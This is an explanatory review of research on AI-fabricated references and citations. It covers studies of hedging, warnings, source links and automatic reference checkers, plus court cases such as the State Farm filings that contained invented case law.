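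The researchers then kept only the responses in which the hedge happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the model's accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because no participant saw a full set of answers with matching hedges. Readers may also respond differently once they learn that the hedges are reliable.

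Matching hedges didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Across these experiments, when people overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge is more useful to someone who can look things up, because it shows them what to check first.

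Other evidence suggests that hedges reduce overreliance. Boie and colleagues cite *"I'm Not Sure, But…"* (2024), an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, which found that people relied less on a model's answers when the answers expressed uncertainty. But readers benefit most when the incorrect answers are the hedged ones, because they can then rely less on those answers instead of on all of them.

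### One warning for every answer

A notice that appears under every answer, true or false, can't help a reader decide which ones to doubt. It could still help indirectly by reminding readers to use what they already know.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found a small effect of this kind. In the study, 419 people each rated the accuracy of 18 answers on a five-point scale. A third of the answers were true, a third contained a subtle fabrication and a third an obvious one. One subtle fabrication was that the sun looks pale violet from space, and the obvious version was that it looks neon green. About half the participants saw every answer with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

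| Type of answer | Average rating, without and with the warning | Fabrications detected, without and with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 → 4.00 | – |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 → 3.13 | 25% → 32% |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 → 2.30 | 48% → 57% |

The warning beside each answer lowered people's belief in fabrications without lowering their belief in true answers. Even so, people missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications, and the warning had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared the false answers. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to invent these falsehoods about everyday topics, where a reader's general knowledge would help more than it would against an invented reference.

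In the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, 186 medical students diagnosed three cases and then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. Some of them saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The researchers suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further.

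That explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't rule out a real effect, because its margin of error includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds that people follow the advice. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the trial can't show whether a warning helps people reject advice that is clearly wrong.

### Declining to answer and leaving out details

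Developers ask their models to express doubt. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2024 document on how the company's models should behave, ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. A model can meet these aims only as far as its training has given it a usable signal of its own errors.

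Under OpenAI's ranking, a model that is likely to be wrong should decline to answer rather than hedge. The threshold for declining is hard to set because, as Boie and colleagues point out, a model that withholds more wrong answers will also withhold more right ones. If model B from the earlier table left out every reference marked 45%, its reader would avoid 22 fabrications but lose 18 real references. That loss may be acceptable in a court filing but not at the start of a literature search, where the reader will check everything anyway.

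Abstention also doesn't make a model's remaining answers reliable. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to supply references, but it fabricated about a fifth of those it did supply.

Leaving out a single detail loses less useful information than declining to answer. The models in that test often invented the co-authors of real papers. A reference with only the first author, title, journal and year would have been shorter and more often correct, and the reader could have found the missing names with a search. But if the paper doesn't exist, leaving out the volume and page numbers removes details that the reader could have used to discover that.

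### When a model hedges too often

People often object that hedging makes a model tiresome to use and teaches users to ignore the warnings. Suppose 5% of a model's statements are false, and it hedges on 80% of the false ones and 30% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it would hedge on 325, of which 285 would be true. Users who checked the hedged statements would find nothing wrong about seven times out of eight, and might reasonably stop checking.

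The usual reply is that hedges should be specific. For example, a reader told "The paper exists, but I'm not sure of the article number" has one quick lookup to do. If the model in the example hedged on only 5% of its true statements, it would hedge on about 88 statements in total, nearly half of them false.

Even a precisely worded hedge is useless if it is attached to the wrong statement. The model needs a good signal of which statements are false, and the evidence from hedging phrases suggests that most models don't yet put such a signal into words. A model that makes fewer false statements needs an even better signal. If only 1% of its statements were false and it still hedged 80% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones, only about one hedge in seven would mark a false statement.

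## Whether source links and automatic checkers shorten the check

A hedge helps only if the model has some signal of its own errors. A link to a source doesn't depend on that signal, because the reader can open the source and compare it with the answer. Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to their statements, which shortens each check because the reader doesn't have to find the source. But a link can also make an answer look already checked to a reader who never opens it.

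Source links can make each check faster but also lead readers to check fewer statements, so readers may catch fewer errors overall. Suppose an answer contains 40 statements, 4 of them false. A reader without links checks 20 at random and catches 2 of the false ones on average. With links, each check takes half as long, but the reader feels safe enough to check only 5 statements, and catches on average one false statement per two such answers.

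### Trusting links without opening them

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were small numbers that showed a web address when hovered over. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer, and others got effectively random addresses taken from earlier participants' questions.

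Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. They hovered over a citation in only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. Even that overstates how much they checked, because hovering shows the web address, not the page. However, they had less reason to check than someone making a real decision, because nothing depended on these answers.

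The evidence is weaker for the claim in Ding and colleagues' abstract that even random citations raised trust. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. In the main text, answers with random citations are compared directly with answers without citations only where people had inspected the citations. Those inspected answers scored 7.55 on average and answers without citations scored 7.73, which was not a significant difference. The people who inspected citations may also have been more suspicious from the start.

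A larger study, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found that people like citations whether or not those citations support the text. On the study's website, people asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the better one. They cast 12,652 votes over seven weeks. Answers with more citations tended to win. Between otherwise equal answers, a lead of one unit on the study's standardised scale of citation counts raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

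For 800 of the conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same effect. A one-unit increase in either raised the chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

These results are correlations, so the citations may not have caused the votes. A model that cites many pages may also have processed more material and produced a better answer. Some of the "irrelevant" citations accompanied claims that went only slightly beyond the source, and a voter could reasonably have liked those answers.

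Other groups of users seem more discerning. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, the number of citations mattered less, and users clearly preferred citations that supported the text. The human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations, and marked down answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. A reader can notice such a mismatch without opening any source. People who ask about research papers may also know some of the works cited.

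The conflict between pleasing answers and accurate citations predates these platforms. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) examined four early chatbots with web search, including Bing Chat. Answers that people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suggested that the chatbots with the most accurate citations often copied or closely paraphrased web pages, so their answers matched the source but didn't always address the question.

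### How often the source supports the claim

In the same 2023 study, about three quarters of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but only about half of the sentences had full support from their citations. A reader who opened every link would therefore have found many sentences that the linked pages didn't fully support.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in medical answers. They built an automatic system, SourceCheckup, that splits an answer into separate statements and compares each one with the sources cited for it, and they applied it to seven models and 800 medical questions. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

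The failure rates of 17% to 33% that Naboulsi cites for legal research tools come from *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), who tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest US legal publishers. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it was wrong or its source didn't support it, so the rates include much more than invented cases. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* gives only the 17% figure for specialised legal tools.

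LexisNexis advertised its linked legal citations as free of "hallucinations". This claim could be literally true if every link opened a real case, but a lawyer could easily take it to mean that the answers were reliable.

Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a design that almost rules out invented references. Every passage in the database has a code, and the model writes only that code after a claim. An ordinary program then confirms that the code belongs to a passage the search found, and replaces it with the full reference from the database. The model never writes an author's name or page number, so it can't invent one, but it can still cite a real passage for a claim it doesn't support. The design also needs a fixed collection of documents, which makes it hard to use on the open web.

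These products and models have since changed, so the rates don't describe the current versions. A more recent test suggests that some remaining errors are harder to see. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on court decisions that were no longer good law. A link to such a decision works, and the decision may contain exactly what the brief claims. To discover the problem, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case.

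### How an automatic reference checker works

Links come with an answer, but a reader can also run a separate program on a finished document. Automatic reference checkers generally work in four steps:

1. The program finds the reference list and splits each entry into fields, such as authors, title, journal, year and DOI.
2. It searches for the work in databases such as Crossref, which holds the records that publishers supply when they register DOIs.
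3. It compares the fields in the reference with the closest record.
4. It flags the reference if it finds no record or if the fields differ too much.

None of these steps requires an understanding of the cited work, but each can go wrong. The program may merge two fields, the database may not cover the subject, and the preprint and journal versions of a paper may have different years. Someone also has to decide how different two titles may be before the program flags them. A strict setting flags mistyped references to real works, while a loose one accepts fabricated references that resemble real papers.

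In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found faults in 33. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
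| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

About half of the flags were wrong even for the better tools, so a flag alone is not enough reason to reject a reference. The tools can still save time. Looking up only the 68 references that RefChecker flagged, instead of all 104, would take about a third less work and miss one faulty reference. Looking up only the 38 that HalluCiteChecker flagged would miss 15 faulty references.

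In this test, HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the sound ones, so a flag barely changed the chance that a reference was faulty. The tool is built for papers in the format of one group of language technology conferences, which may explain part of the result.

Nearly a third of the references in this test were faulty. An ordinary paper would have a smaller share, so the flags would be wrong far more often. If only 10 of 1,000 references were faulty, a tool with RefChecker's detection and false-alarm rates would flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 500 sound ones. An editor could skip almost half of the lookups, but about 98% of the flags would be false alarms.

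The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. "Faulty" covers wrong DOIs and mistakes about whether a paper had appeared in print, as well as works that don't exist, so the counts can't show how well each tool finds fabricated references.

Badalova and Mayr trace many of the errors to misread PDFs, formatting problems and gaps in the databases. An author can avoid some of these errors by giving the tool the original reference file instead of a PDF. Publishers often have files in which the fields of each reference are already separated. In the *Lancet* audit, which used such files, 91% of the flags were correct, though the audit covered only references with an identifier. This suggests publishers could run much more reliable checks than a reader who has only the PDF.

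Legal citations are easier to process because they follow a standard pattern of volume, series and page. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free service for developers that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. A match shows only that the citation leads to some case. Jackie Schafer, founder of the citation-checking company Clearbrief, told The Daily Record that AI can alter a number in a citation, which is hard to spot by eye. The altered citation might still lead to a real case, so the user has to confirm that it is the intended one.

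### When a search finds a work that doesn't exist

Some databases used to check whether a work exists contain records of invented works, so finding a record doesn't prove that the work is real. Google Scholar's software extracts the reference lists from the papers it covers and tries to match each entry to a work in its index. When it finds no match, it may create a new record, marked "CITATION", with details copied from the reference. This is useful for real works that aren't online, such as print-only books, but it may also create a record for an invented work that a paper cites.

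Tay describes a nonexistent work that had a Google Scholar record with 43 citations. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the error may have started with a person. Tay cautions that these papers come from very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong.

When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the invented work, it replied that the work existed and pointed to a web page of another journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake because it found a social media post about it, but the result changed with the wording of the question. Library software can also turn a fabricated reference into what looks like a catalogue entry, from which a reader can request a copy.

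As more invented works gain records, finding a reference becomes weaker evidence that it is real. If a lookup found 30 of the 100 fabricated references in the imaginary list instead of 5, the chance that a reference it found was fabricated would rise from 0.6% to 3.3%. A reference it didn't find would still have a 72% chance of being fabricated.

Tay notes that two other databases, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, don't seem to create records for unmatched references. Their software may still link a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title, which gives that paper a false citation. RefChecker has a language model search the web for suspicious references, so it could make the same mistake ChatGPT made in Tay's test.

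A reader can avoid most of this trouble by looking for the work itself and ignoring citations of it. An abstract on the publisher's site is good evidence that a paper exists. The last step in Linardon and colleagues' procedure was to open the journal issue where the paper should appear, which works however many people have cited it.

### Why support is harder to automate

To check whether a source supports a claim, someone has to judge what both texts mean. Suppose a chatbot cites a trial in which a drug reduced deaths and concludes that a particular patient should take that drug first. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* (Colson and Ballard, 2026) uses a similar example. The trial can show whether the drug reduced deaths among its participants, but a doctor still has to find out whether later evidence and current guidelines agree, and whether the drug suits this patient.

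A source can also partly support a claim. Colson and Ballard list six possible verdicts: directly supported, supported with a qualification, going beyond the source, contradicted, not addressed, and source unavailable. A checker that shows only a tick or a cross hides these differences. Colson and Ballard also warn that people who confirm one statement may then trust the statements around it, so each claim needs its own check.

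Language models can judge whether a source supports a statement, but they make errors. In a preprint version of the SourceCheckup study, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of these judgements. If a checker were right 88% of the time about both supported and unsupported statements, and 300 of 1,000 statements were unsupported, it would flag 264 of the unsupported statements and 84 of the supported ones. A reader who examined only the flagged statements would check about a third of the total and miss 36 unsupported ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 were unsupported, nearly three quarters of the flagged statements would be supported.

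Many people will ask a chatbot whether a claim is true and read its explanation instead of the source. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested this with 80 online workers in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. People who read a model's explanation judged claims faster than people who read search results, and about as accurately. But when the explanation was wrong, they tended to believe it.

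The researchers then had the model argue both for and against each claim. This reduced overreliance, but people did no better overall than with search results. They also did no better with both search results and an explanation than with search results alone. An explanation therefore saves time when the model is right, but it adds little accuracy for someone who already has the source.

Some citation checkers sold to lawyers leave the lawyer to judge whether a source supports the claim. Clearbrief displays source documents beside the brief so the lawyer can compare them. CiteSentinel flags cases and statutes that may not exist. Its co-founder Brent Britton told The Daily Record that the company was still working on a feature to determine whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

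### The State Farm filings

In August 2026, lawyers for the insurer State Farm apologised to a Los Angeles court for citing cases that don't exist. A homeowner in Carson, California, had sued the company over its handling of her claim after a house fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI hallucinated case law in insurance company's filings* (2026), her lawyer Michael Shaolian noticed the errors first. State Farm's outside lawyer Jacquelene Robinson told the court that she had used Irys, an AI product made for legal work, and had failed to check the citations.

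According to *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa's commentary on the case, Robinson's review found seven invented cases across eight filings, as well as wrong case names and quotations that the cited decisions didn't contain. Robinson said she had mistakenly believed that Irys was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, an established legal database, and that it ran its own citation check.

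Robinson's account is plausible, although she had an obvious reason to give it, since misunderstanding a product sounds better than not caring whether the cases were real. Brinsa notes that Irys's current documentation describes a separate function for checking whether citations exist and are still good law. A lawyer who knows that a product can check citations might easily assume that it has done so. Nobody has established which features Robinson had or used.

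A judge later ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99 over the filings. According to *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* (Capriel, 2026), a sanction of $1,000 would have required a notice to the State Bar of California, which disciplines lawyers. The other side had checked the filings, as in *Mata v. Avianca*.

### When an aid lowers the cost

A checking tool is most useful if it reports what it did for each item. A lawyer who reads "Case found, content not compared" knows which work remains, while a tick beside the citation could mean anything from a database match to a full reading. The tool should also list the references it couldn't process, because otherwise they look the same as references that passed.

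A checker's pass is useful only if sound references pass more often than faulty ones. In the test by Badalova and Mayr, RefChecker passed 36 references, of which 1 was faulty. HalRef passed 27, of which 9 were faulty, about the same share as in the whole set. Showing HalRef's passes as green ticks would have made those references look safer without helping the reader tell which were sound. Asking a chatbot to confirm its own references has a similar weakness unless the chatbot consults an independent record of the cited work.

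Links save more time if they open the relevant passage instead of the first page of a long document. If 5% of statements are wrong and such a link cuts a check from 30 minutes to two, checking saves time on average when an undetected error would waste more than 40 minutes, instead of more than ten hours. The reader may still need the surrounding pages, since a qualification can appear outside the linked passage. The saving also depends on people opening the link, and participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues rarely came close to doing so.

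A text can also change after it has been checked. Two partners at a Maryland law firm researched their cases in Westlaw and then used an AI system to edit the briefs, which reached the court with inaccurate quotations. According to The Daily Record, the partners told a federal judge that the system had introduced errors during editing. A check of the original drafts could not have caught those errors. The firm has stopped using the tool to edit documents that contain case citations.
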